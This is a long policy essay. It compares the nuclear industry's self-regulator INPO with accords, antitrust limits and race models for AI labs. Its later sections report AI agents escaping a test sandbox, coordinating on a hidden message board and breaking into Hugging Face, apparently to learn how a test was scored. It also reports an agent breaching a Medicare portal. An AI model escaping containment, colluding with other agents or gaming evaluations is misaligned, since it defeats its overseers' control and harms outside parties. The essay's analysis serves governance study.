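On 28 March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania and let cooling water escape. The operators misread their instruments, thought the reactor had too much water and cut back the emergency supply. About half the core melted, though little radiation got out. Eighteen months earlier the same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators there had made the same mistake. Their reactor was running at low power and they realised what was wrong after about 20 minutes, but nobody passed the lesson on to the operators at Three Mile Island.

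The accident also hurt companies that had nothing to do with it. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had other reactors by the same manufacturer shut down for changes, and it stopped issuing new operating licences for months. President Carter's commission on the accident recommended that the industry set and police its own safety standards. By December the power companies had founded INPO.

Devanney, a blogger on nuclear power, attributes the companies' haste to insurance. Under the federal Price-Anderson Act, the owners of all the country's reactors have to contribute if an accident at any one of them causes more damage than its own insurance covers. But in 1979 an owner could owe at most $5 million per reactor for each accident, which was small compared with the cost of a plant. (The limit is now roughly $160 million.) The companies probably had more reason to fear that a second accident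 would turn the public against nuclear power altogether.

Suppose 50 companies each had a 1-in-1,000 chance every year of an accident bad enough to close the whole industry. The chance of at least one such accident would be 1 − 0.999⁵⁰, or about 4.9 per cent a year. If one company made its own plants completely safe, the chance would fall only to about 4.8 per cent. That company would gain far more if the other 49 improved, but they would probably not accept inspections unless it accepted them too.

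### Inspections, grades and event reports

About every two years, INPO sends a team of 15 to 20 people to each plant for roughly two weeks. Some of them are experienced staff on loan from other power companies. They watch the operators at work, read maintenance records and report their findings to the company's chief executive. INPO then gives the plant a grade from 1, the best, to 5.

INPO does not publish the grades, but in the 1980s its second president, Zack Pate, began showing them, with the companies' names, to chief executives at INPO's annual conference. An executive whose plant did badly had to face the people whose businesses he was endangering. Poor grades can also raise a company's insurance premiums, because the power companies' mutual insurer takes the grades into account when it sets them. The insurer also requires the companies to belong to INPO.

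Plants also report faults and near misses to INPO, whose staff pick out the serious ones and send warnings to every member. For the worst, INPO recommends specific changes, and its inspectors check on their next visit whether each plant has made them. This was meant to prevent lessons like the one from Davis-Besse from being lost again.

The public sees very little of this. The Critical Mass Energy Project, a campaign group, sued for INPO reports that the NRC held. It lost in 1992, when a federal appeals court ruled that the government could keep material confidential if a company had provided it voluntarily and would not normally publish it. Members can therefore be frank with INPO, but people who live near a plant can't find out its grade.

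The members also control the organisation that grades them. According to the NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report*, INPO's board consisted of 12 chief executives and two presidents of member companies. At least two directors had to have recent experience directly supervising a power plant.

Joseph Rees, a political scientist, explained in his 1994 book *Hostages of Each Other* why this worked. In his account, many companies had run their reactors much like coal plants, where a breakdown mainly costs money. INPO's early leaders and many of its staff came from Admiral Rickover's nuclear navy and brought its stricter habits. Over time INPO gave the industry a shared idea of what a well-run plant looked like, and executives became ashamed of falling short. Rees thought shame alone was not enough, and cited the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania as one of his main examples.

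### What it took to change Peach Bottom

INPO had known for years that Philadelphia Electric was running its Peach Bottom nuclear plant badly. Its inspectors criticised the plant repeatedly and its leaders warned the company's executives, who changed little. On 31 March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after a tip that operators were sleeping in the control room, and investigators found that they had also been playing video games.

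INPO became much more forceful after the shutdown. It reviewed the company's recovery plan, and in January 1988 Pate wrote that the plan would not work because the problem was the company's senior management. The letter went to the board and soon became public. Within months the president had resigned and the chairman had announced his early retirement. The reactors did not restart until 1989.

INPO had identified the problem well before the NRC acted, and it was willing to blame the company's leaders, which regulators often avoid doing. But its private warnings had failed for years. Philadelphia Electric could ignore a bad grade while the plant was running, and had to take INPO's opinion seriously only once it needed the NRC's permission to restart.

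### The safety record and Davis-Besse

American reactors became much more reliable after 1979. The average reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns in 1980 and fewer than one a year by the late 1990s. Over the same period, plants' output rose from about 56 per cent of the maximum possible to well over 80 per cent. No American power reactor has melted down since Three Mile Island. According to NucNet, the NRC placed 90 of 95 reactors in the top category in its assessments for 2025, and the other five had only one or two minor problems to fix.

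It is hard to say how much of this INPO caused. Every company with a reactor joined, so there are no non-members for comparison. The NRC also imposed many new requirements after Three Mile Island, and several of the worst plants closed. The NRC's ratings are also not entirely independent of the industry, since the regulator developed them with the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, according to NEI's *The 25th Anniversary of the ROP and How Nuclear has Changed*.

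The worst failure came at Davis-Besse itself, where workers in March 2002 found a hole about the size of a football in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Boric acid, which the plant added to its cooling water to absorb neutrons, had been leaking through a cracked nozzle for years and had eaten through more than six inches of steel. Only a stainless steel lining less than half an inch thick held the water in. If it had burst, the reactor would have started losing coolant, much as Three Mile Island had.

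There had been plenty of warnings. Air filters that normally lasted weeks were clogging with rust every day or two, and a photograph from 2000 showed red streaks down the lid. INPO's teams visited the plant during those years but did not find the damage.

The NRC had reason to suspect damage at Davis-Besse because inspectors had found cracked nozzles at similar plants. In the autumn of 2001, NRC staff drafted an order requiring the plant to shut down for an inspection by the end of the year. The plant's owner, FirstEnergy, objected, and the NRC let the reactor run until 16 February 2002. The agency's own inspector general later concluded that a wish to spare the company expense had strongly influenced that decision. FirstEnergy gained about seven weeks of operation, but the plant then stayed shut for two years, at a cost of around $600 million.

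Having two overseers did not help much here, because both relied on a company that had stopped looking for problems. INPO tried to define the missing attitudes in *Principles for a Strong Nuclear Safety Culture* (2004). INPO and the NRC remain close, and they jointly prepared the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026), which the United States submits for review by other countries. INPO is also eager to show how its work helps companies benefit from growing demand for nuclear power, according to Nuclear News' *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (2026). An inspector that also promotes its value to the industry's growth risks the conflict of interest that ruined the Atomic Energy Commission.

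### Did it depend on a lack of competition?

In 1979 most American power companies were local monopolies, and state commissions set their prices. A company could share a better maintenance routine with another without losing customers. This lack of competition made INPO much easier to set up, but it may not have been essential.

From the late 1990s, many states opened their electricity markets, and power companies sold about half the country's reactors to firms that had to compete on price. Critics feared that the new owners would neglect safety. In a 2014 study, the economist Catherine Hausman compared reactors before and after these sales, using unsold reactors as a control group. She found that safety had not worsened and that some measures had improved. INPO kept operating throughout this period.

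Competition among the reactor owners was probably compatible with safety because they competed mainly on cost, as electricity is the same whoever generates it. Unplanned shutdowns are expensive, so a well-run reactor was usually both safer and more profitable. An owner also gained no lasting advantage by restarting a month before anyone else.

AI companies compete on what their models can do, and releasing a model first can win customers and investors. Some safety work helps sales, since businesses do not want an AI agent that deletes their files. But a lab that spends three extra months checking whether a model is deceiving its testers may lose customers to a lab that skips the check. A body like INPO would have to impose delays even though members could not expect to recover the lost sales, and it would need a way to keep them from defecting.

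### What antitrust law allows

The labs could try to prevent defection by promising one another to wait, but in the United States such a promise may be illegal. Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some of these agreements as automatically illegal, including deals between rivals to fix prices or limit output. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing whether the agreement harms competition more than it helps. Private plaintiffs who win can collect three times their losses.

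The National Cooperative Research Act of 1984 reduced the antitrust risk of joint research. Courts must judge a joint research venture under the rule of reason. If its members notify the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission within 90 days of signing their agreement, they are liable only for actual damages rather than triple that amount. Congress extended the law to joint production in 1993 and to standards bodies in 2004, though the 2004 extension does not protect the companies that help write the standards.

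Labs that worked together on a test for deception could probably use this law, but it would be much less help to labs that agreed to delay releasing their models. The Act generally excludes agreements that restrict what members sell or what other research they do, unless the restriction protects the venture's own secrets or serves a few other narrow purposes. That exclusion does not make a delay illegal, but the labs would have to defend it under ordinary antitrust law.

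Labs accused of breaking antitrust law by agreeing on safety rules would naturally argue that racing is dangerous, but the Supreme Court rejected a similar argument in 1978. The National Society of Professional Engineers had forbidden its members to compete on price, claiming that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Court held that a defendant could not justify a restraint by arguing that competition itself was harmful. Labs would do better to argue that common rules made the market work better, for instance by letting customers compare the safety of different models. That argument might well justify a shared test, but it is a weaker justification for an agreement not to release models before an agreed date.

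Rivals can also abuse standards. In the early 1980s makers of steel electrical conduit, the pipe that holds wiring, wanted to keep plastic conduit out of a widely used safety code. They recruited 230 people to join the association that wrote the code, took them to its annual meeting and won the vote by 394 to 390. A plastic conduit maker sued, and in 1988 the Supreme Court refused to give a steel conduit maker immunity.

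On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay calling on AI labs to cooperate in slowing development. He wrote that the government should at least allow them to talk by issuing "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). The leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, responded favourably. Six days later, four subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued all four firms over the supposed slowdown, claiming that slower progress would reduce the value of their subscriptions.

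The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down by itself, and they do not claim that the safety concerns are fake. Stan (2026) points out in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the complaint relies on public statements and contains no internal documents. That may be a serious weakness, since executives can agree that slower progress would be good without promising to slow down. But the plaintiffs also cite Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were taking a legal risk. If that argument succeeds, companies will learn to discuss safety less openly.

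Few people want Congress to solve this by exempting AI labs from antitrust law. Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to it. Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) collected the views of antitrust experts from across the political spectrum. Most opposed an exemption but wanted guidance from the agencies, perhaps through a business review letter, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it currently intends to challenge a plan. Such a letter would help but would not stop private plaintiffs like the chatbot subscribers from suing.

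The labs could avoid much of the risk by agreeing on how to test a model and leaving each lab to decide what to do if its own model fails. Customers and governments could then judge that decision. If something stronger were needed, a government with the legal power could order the delay itself, without an agreement among the labs.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's preferred term for AI). The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. The two-page accord, as Mascellino describes it, calls for four layers of control at every company that trains and deploys frontier models.

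In the first layer, staff monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use. They look for dangers such as help with biological or chemical weapons, and try to ensure that models don't break into computer systems. The second layer is an internal team that checks that this monitoring works and that somebody fixes the problems it finds. The third is an independent outside auditor or evaluator, who also assesses the controls. Finally, an independent board committee receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company acts.

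This is a sensible design for a single company. Before the Columbia accident, NASA's managers could fail to pass an engineer's doubts on to their superiors, and a board committee that hears directly from auditors might catch such doubts. But the committee's members still owe a duty to the company's shareholders, who would bear much of the cost of a delay. INPO's inspectors also report to a company's leaders, but other chief executives see the grade too. The accord does not provide for sharing results in this way, though the signatories could add it, since they agreed to meet regularly to develop standards.

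The accord is voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. The vice president said the administration preferred working with the companies to regulating them (Robles, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, 2026). Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called the accord "a start" (The Hitavada, *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’*, 2026), and according to its text, some of its measures may eventually become law. For now, a company that skipped its audit would face embarrassment at most, and only if the omission were discovered.

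### The Super Intelligence Force

The federal Super Intelligence Force could become the outside pressure the accord lacks. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. At its first meeting, on 15 October 2026, it adopted a charter giving it 120 days, until about 12 February 2027, to work out how the government should handle AI. It also commissioned a report on AI risks from the President's science advisers but did not discuss new laws or rules, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). Clayton and the national cyber director will also run a working group on the accord.

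The Force had already told AI companies that they must disclose incidents immediately, after Anthropic reported that one of its models had submitted visa applications to a real government website during testing. It put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of building a system for labs to warn the government of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. The day after the meeting, three federal agencies published voluntary advice on preparing for and responding to incidents during AI model training (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*).

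The Force's leaders warned that "delayed notification" would "not be tolerated" but named no penalty. Nuclear companies have much clearer duties. They must tell the NRC about certain events within hours and follow up with written reports, most of which the NRC publishes. They also send fuller and more candid accounts to INPO in confidence. A regulator can therefore learn that something went wrong even if the engineers give their frankest explanation only to their peers.

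The Frontier Model Forum, through which the labs share information about threats, wants to keep its exchanges separate from any legal duty to report. The nuclear arrangement suggests that this can work, provided the legal duty exists. If Michael's system sends reports only to officials, the other labs may not learn from them. Three Mile Island's operators, for example, needed the news from Davis-Besse more than officials in Washington did.

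### The planned standards authority

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a body closer to INPO. They hope to launch a Standards Authority for Frontier AI by the end of 2026 or in early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. It would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, and certify outside auditors. Certifying auditors could fix a gap in the accord, which does not specify who is qualified to audit a frontier model.

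The planners were still debating whether the authority should test models itself, according to 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese account of the same reporting. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already does some testing, but some planners doubted that it had the resources to keep up. The planners also had not decided who could join. They did not expect Meta or most developers of open-weight models to face evaluation in the first round, though a sufficiently capable model could bring them in later.

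Meta's absence would be a serious gap. INPO's members could trust that everyone with a reactor faced the same inspections. If a major lab stays outside the new authority, the members will worry about losing customers to that lab whenever they consider a delay. Gold (2026) reports in *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* that Zuckerberg had advised Trump against the idea. Open-weight developers, by contrast, worry that their larger competitors will write standards they cannot meet.

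The founders' model is FINRA, a private body that regulates American stockbrokers. By law, nearly every firm that sells securities to the public must belong to it, and it can fine brokers or expel them from the business. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, approves most of FINRA's rules and hears appeals against its punishments. Courts have often protected such bodies from antitrust suits because a federal agency supervises them.

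In July 2026, the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* said that the industry and the administration might soon agree on a regulator of this kind. Stan's (2026) *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* explains that the labs wanted federal oversight at first, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration. The labs are now going ahead without federal oversight, so their authority can't compel a company to join, has no announced power to punish one, and may have little protection if it is sued.

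| | INPO | White House accord | Super Intelligence Force | Planned standards authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who takes part? | Every company that runs a US power reactor | Six companies | Federal officials, who expect reports from all AI developers | Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, with wider membership undecided |
| Who inspects? | INPO staff and people from other plants | An internal team and an outside auditor | Nobody so far | Certified auditors, and perhaps its own staff |
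| Who sees the results? | The plant's owner, and other members' chief executives see the grade | A committee of the company's board | Federal officials would see incident reports | Undecided |
| What can a bad result cost? | Standing among peers, higher premiums, and possibly trouble with the NRC | No set penalty | No set penalty | Undecided |

### What an INPO for AI would still need

AI labs have less reason than power companies to fear one another's accidents. In 2026 the administration ordered the shutdown of one Anthropic model, Fable 5, and customers could switch to another company's. A competitor may therefore gain from a lab's accident, whereas power companies mostly lost from Three Mile Island. A large enough AI disaster would probably bring strict rules for every lab, but labs have to imagine such a disaster, while INPO's founders had just lived through one.

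Inspections would also be more sensitive at AI labs. An engineer visiting a nuclear plant sees little that would help a competitor, but someone who examined how a lab trained its latest model could take valuable methods back to a rival. The labs could use inspectors who do not work for a rival, and bar them from joining one for a year or two afterward. They could also let rivals test finished models without showing them how the models were trained, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2025. The grades could still be shared at a meeting of chief executives, since a number from 1 to 5 reveals no training methods.

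INPO also had time to improve. It took more than a decade to bring emergency shutdowns down to low levels, and reactors hardly changed in that time. An authority that visited each AI lab every two years would miss several generations of models between visits. It would need permanent staff at the labs, or at least an inspection before every major training run and release.

Above all, an AI authority would need a regulator that could act when a company ignored its grades. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 is a first step. It requires large developers to publish and follow safety plans, and to report serious incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) expects how California carries out the law to affect AI governance across the country and abroad.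 But the maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which a frontier lab could easily afford, and the law gives the state no power like the one the NRC used at Peach Bottom.

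## Whether competition makes labs less safe

Supporters of a merger generally believe that competition pushes the labs into risks they would otherwise avoid. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) turned this belief into a short mathematical model. Economists are still extending the model and disputing its results.

### How the race model works

In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team's capability, *c*, is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and µ. Each team then chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*, whatever precautions the losers took.

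A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 the team does not mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. µ measures how much skill matters compared with taking risks. When µ is 2, the strongest possible team's lead over the weakest is twice what any team could gain by abandoning all its precautions.

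Armstrong and his colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no team would want to change on its own. The calculation is simplest if nobody knows any team's capability, even their own. Suppose every team has chosen the same *s*, and one of them cuts its safety by a tiny amount, *d*. Its chance of winning rises by *d*/µ, and each win it takes from a rival is worth *es* to it. But it had a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway, and in that case it has added *d* to the chance of disaster. Cutting safety stops paying when *es*/µ equals 1/*n*, which gives

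s = µ / (en)

If the formula gives more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. Adding teams raises the risk because each team is less likely to win anyway, so its own carelessness does it less harm on average. Enmity raises the risk because it makes losing worse.

If everyone knows everyone's capability, the outcome depends on the leader's margin over the second team, Δ. To overtake a leader with safety *s*, the second team would have to cut its own safety below *s* − Δ, so winning would be worth less than *s* − Δ to it on average. Losing would be worth *s*(1 − *e*). The second team has no reason to overtake if losing is worth at least *s* − Δ, so the leader can choose a safety level as high as Δ/*e* and still win. If it is 0.3 ahead and *e* is 1, it chooses a safety level of 0.3 and accepts a 70 per cent chance of disaster.

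In between, each team may know only its own capability. It then chooses *s* = *c*/(*en* − *e* + 1), so the weakest teams take the most risk. Averaging over all the capabilities the teams might have gives the chance of disaster. With µ = 2, the results are:

| What the teams know | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
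| Only their own capability | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

Information raises the risk of disaster here mainly because a leader that finds a rival close behind has a reason to drop precautions. But information can also lower the risk. With two teams, µ = 1 and *e* = 0.5, the chance of disaster is 56 per cent if each team knows only its own capability and 42 per cent if both know everything, because a weak team that learns it is well ahead no longer needs to drop precautions.

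Extra teams can also reduce the risk in some cases. If teams know only their own capability, µ is 5 and *e* is 0.5, the risk falls from 3 per cent with two teams to about 1 per cent with five. This is because a weak and therefore reckless team is less likely to win against more rivals. But Armstrong and his colleagues thought such cases were unusual, and recommended encouraging groups to merge.

In this model, a team with no rivals would choose complete safety, because competition is the only reason for cutting corners that the model includes. It leaves out budgets, promised launch dates and honest mistakes. NASA's Shuttle managers had no American competitor and still put the schedule first, so the model probably overestimates how much a merger would improve safety.

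### Adding luck and time to the race

In the original model, the team with the highest score always wins, but a real research team can be ahead and still lose to a luckier rival. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to the model with a number called decisiveness, *m*, which sets how much a lead improves the odds of winning. A lead of 0.1 gives a 65 per cent chance of winning when *m* is 6 and makes winning almost certain when *m* is 60.

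Races are usually safer when decisiveness is low, because a team then gains little by cutting corners. A larger role for luck can also reverse the result about information. Two rivals that learn each other's capabilities may feel less pressure to cut corners if they are far apart, or drop their precautions if they are close. In Emery-Xu and his colleagues' example, full information is safer than private information when *m* is below about 6.

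They also considered races in which either the winner's or the loser's tests can cause a disaster. Both sides then take less care, because each side's own precautions only partly protect it. This seems closer to the position of AI labs, which all test and run powerful models whether or not they are ahead.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. In the model, when the same total resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed. Beyond a certain number of firms, each keeps racing even though it expects building AGI to harm it more than help it, because a disaster caused by a rival would hurt it anyway.

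UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* reports that researchers considered remedies besides merging the firms. They found that a firm that convincingly commits to slower development should lead its competitors to slow down too. A government project designed for safety could also encourage private firms to be more careful while they continued to compete.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, compared three racing labs with the same labs under a common limit on research. The comparison covers the period between AI that automates machine learning engineering and AI that outperforms top human experts in every field. The racing labs get through this period in 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. Under the common limit, it takes them 69 months, with about a 4 per cent chance. If the labs kept racing but raised the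 share of their computing power devoted to safety from 5 to 25 per cent, the chance would fall only to 54 per cent.

These numbers describe a scenario. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 per cent from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set how strongly his labs compete so that they would race at the speed he had assumed. His comparison of remedies is more useful. A lab that slows down alone achieves much less than a rule that binds every lab, because its rivals slow down less than it does. The rule removes the incentive to race without any labs having to merge.

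Firms might even hold back without a rule. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time and would both permanently lose their profits in a disaster. They risk a disaster whenever AI gets ahead of safety research, which advances at a steady pace. Suppose profits would grow by 20 per cent a year if both firms raced and by 10 per cent if both kept to the pace of safety research. The firms would then be better off holding back together if racing carried a disaster risk of more than about 10 per cent a year. But restraint can last only if neither firm could gain by breaking away. In the model, firms therefore race when the risk is low and hold back when it is high. In between, either behaviour can last, depending on what each firm expects of the other.

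Transparency helps in this model because a firm that can hide its progress for a while can build a larger lead before its rival responds, which makes breaking away more tempting. Armstrong and his colleagues got a different answer partly because the teams in their model choose only once, so a team that finds a rival close behind can't wait to see whether the rival will slow down.

Whether firms race also depends on how much they trust each other to stop. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models firms that can stop for good but do not see at once whether a rival has stopped. If each thinks it fairly likely that the other will never stop, both race until disaster. With more trust, both may stop early. Quicker detection can sometimes prevent this by tempting each firm to wait for the other to stop first. Even when firms see each other's decisions immediately, they develop the technology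 at least as far as a monopolist would. That gives some support to a merger, though the difference between competing firms and a monopolist may be small.

Competition can also lead firms to delay releasing AI. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) found in *AI Safety and Competition* that firms may release AI too early to gain a first-mover advantage, or wait so that a rival discovers the dangers at its own expense.

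### Rivals that a merger would leave

A national merger would still leave foreign competitors. Suppose the five teams in the table were four American labs and one Chinese lab, all five knew one another's capabilities, and enmity was 0.5. Merging the four American labs would cut the chance of disaster from 45 to 23 per cent. But if the merger turned a commercial contest into a national one and raised enmity to 1, the chance would fall only to 42 per cent.

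This calculation leaves out the merged project's larger lead, which would let it be more careful. The size of the increase in enmity is a guess. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that China does not yet appear to be racing towards superintelligence, but might start if Americans keep insisting that it is.

Teams within a single project may also race each other, as Forethought points out. In 1952 the Atomic Energy Commission opened a second nuclear weapons laboratory, at Livermore in California, partly so that Los Alamos would have a competitor. The two laboratories then competed for decades to design weapons for the same government. Managers of a joint AI project might likewise assign two teams to the same problem, hoping for faster results. But they could order both teams to stop, which nobody can do to two private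 labs without legal authority.

### Whether carelessness costs customers

Competition can make companies safer if customers avoid the careless ones. *Racing to the Precipice* does not model customers, but *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) describes a race in which developers share the market in proportion to their speed. A careless developer may be exposed, and then nobody buys its products in that round.

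Suppose that skipping precautions doubles a developer's speed. Against one careful rival, it would win two-thirds of the market, compared with half if both were careful. If exposure meant losing that whole share, carelessness would stop being worthwhile once the chance of exposure passed 25 per cent, because three-quarters of two-thirds is a half. This threshold would be higher if precautions were expensive or if finishing first also brought a large prize.

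Forethought suggests that labs may also publish safety research to appear more responsible than their competitors, and look for faults in one another's models. It adds that customers will reward safety only if they want it and can recognise it. The people a model harms are often not its customers, so they cannot punish the developer by switching to a competitor. Several leading developers have adopted voluntary safety measures anyway, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found little evidence on whether these work in the long run.

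### People in an experimental race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of people play a simple race. In each round, a player chose either safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and earned more money immediately. Unsafe choices also raised the chance that a player who won or tied would suffer a setback, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group. A race lasted at least five rounds, and each round after that had a 20 per cent chance of being the last.

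The experimenters predicted that players would be more careful when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60 per cent, and that players' general attitude to risk would affect their choices. The results supported neither prediction. But when the experimenters searched the data for other patterns, they found that players were more likely to choose unsafe development if their opponent had just done so. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks than those who were ahead, though that result was weaker and depended on the details of the analysis.

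This fits the idea that labs copy one another's carelessness, but the experimenters had not planned to test it, so other researchers should repeat the experiment before anyone relies on it. Because every player was in a race, the experiment cannot show whether the same people would have been more careful working alone, which a merger's supporters need to know. The players also risked only their own winnings, whereas an AI disaster could harm everyone.

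### Safety promises that depend on rivals

Nobody can make that comparison for the labs either, because no government runs a single frontier project. But the labs' safety policies show how they expect competition to affect them.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out the safeguards a model needs before release. Since a revision in April 2025, it has let OpenAI relax these requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened. It must also announce the change, judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards stricter than the other developer's. These conditions should prevent OpenAI from becoming the least careful lab, but if every lab adopted the same clause, the least careful one would set the minimum for all of them.

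Anthropic's policy also used to let it lower its safeguards if a less careful developer got ahead. In February 2026 the company went further and dropped its 2023 promise not to train more capable models until it had adequate safeguards for them. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time magazine that stopping while competitors continued would not help anyone. The revised policy still called for a delay if Anthropic's leaders believed that it was ahead in the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

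Anthropic's change is some of the best evidence that competition weakens safety commitments, because the company gave competition as its reason, though a company can blame its rivals for a decision it wanted to make anyway. A conditional promise is also not always worse than an absolute one. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, firms hold back partly because they expect a rival to respond if they don't. If a competitor knows that its own carelessness would allow OpenAI to relax its safety commitments, it might be more careful, but only if it fears the result more than it values the lead.

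### The July 2026 call for a way to slow down

Many of the labs' own staff think the labs may need help to slow down. On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier" (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The signatories included Anthropic's Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for slowing AI development, especially once AI systems begin designing their own successors.

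The signatories did not ask any company to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, told Nolan that many of them did not want a pause now but wanted the option of one later. With outside verification, each lab could check that the others had slowed down.

The companies' leaders had said much the same in January. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said when asked that he thought he would support a pause if he knew that every competitor would join it. Amodei agreed but doubted that anyone could enforce such a deal.

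These statements show that people inside the labs feel pressure from their rivals, and some of them were asking for limits on their own employers, but we can't tell from the statements how much less safe the pressure has made any particular model. A slowdown could also suit companies that are already ahead, and critics of government intervention have warned that such intervention might mainly protect established firms. Bueno de Mesquita and his colleagues offer another explanation, that a firm may want rules for everyone because they relieve the pressure on it to keep up.

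### OpenAI's agents and the Hugging Face break-in

The staff statement followed a serious accident in July 2026. During a test of hacking ability, two OpenAI models, the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype, exploited an unknown software flaw to get out of an isolated computer environment. They then used stolen passwords and other weaknesses to enter the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face discovered the intrusion, contained it and reported it to the police days before OpenAI linked it to the test.

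OpenAI first said that the models had broken in to steal the test answers. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* in August. It found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had been communicating on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be learning how the test was scored rather than stealing the answers.

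Several outside experts told Fortune that the episode might have crossed OpenAI's "critical" threshold, at which the company has promised to pause development until it has better controls. OpenAI did not confirm this, but it deactivated and encrypted the prototype and restricted researchers' access to it.

The accident shows that a leading lab could not contain its own agents and did not notice for days that they had escaped. Showing that competition was the cause is much harder. OpenAI never meant to release the prototype, so pressure to meet a launch date doesn't explain why it tested the prototype with such weak barriers. Rivalry may have pushed the company to build more capable agents before it knew how to monitor them. But a joint project would want to run the same kind of test, and it could make the same mistake with more powerful models.

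### The Medicare breach and California's lawsuit

An OpenAI agent had already breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June 2026, but the Australian government did not hear about it until September. Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) that the prime minister considered the direct effects minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

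If the delay occurred because OpenAI took months to discover the breach, its monitoring was poor. If OpenAI knew earlier and said nothing, it may have feared losing customers to a competitor or simply wanted to avoid embarrassment. State monopolies also want to avoid embarrassment, as the Atomic Energy Commission's 1947 memorandum on secrecy showed.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that the Hugging Face attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). No court has ruled on the claim. The case could still produce useful evidence, because the state's lawyers may obtain internal messages about why OpenAI chose its safeguards. Investigators of the Columbia accident could trace the effect of a deadline on NASA's decisions only because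 they had the agency's emails, schedules and staff interviews, and nobody outside OpenAI has a comparable record of its decisions.

Incident counts alone would be misleading, because a lab that investigates its failures and publishes them will appear more dangerous than one that does neither. A secret national project might report no accidents, and outsiders could not tell whether it was safer or disclosed less.

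### Safety research under competition

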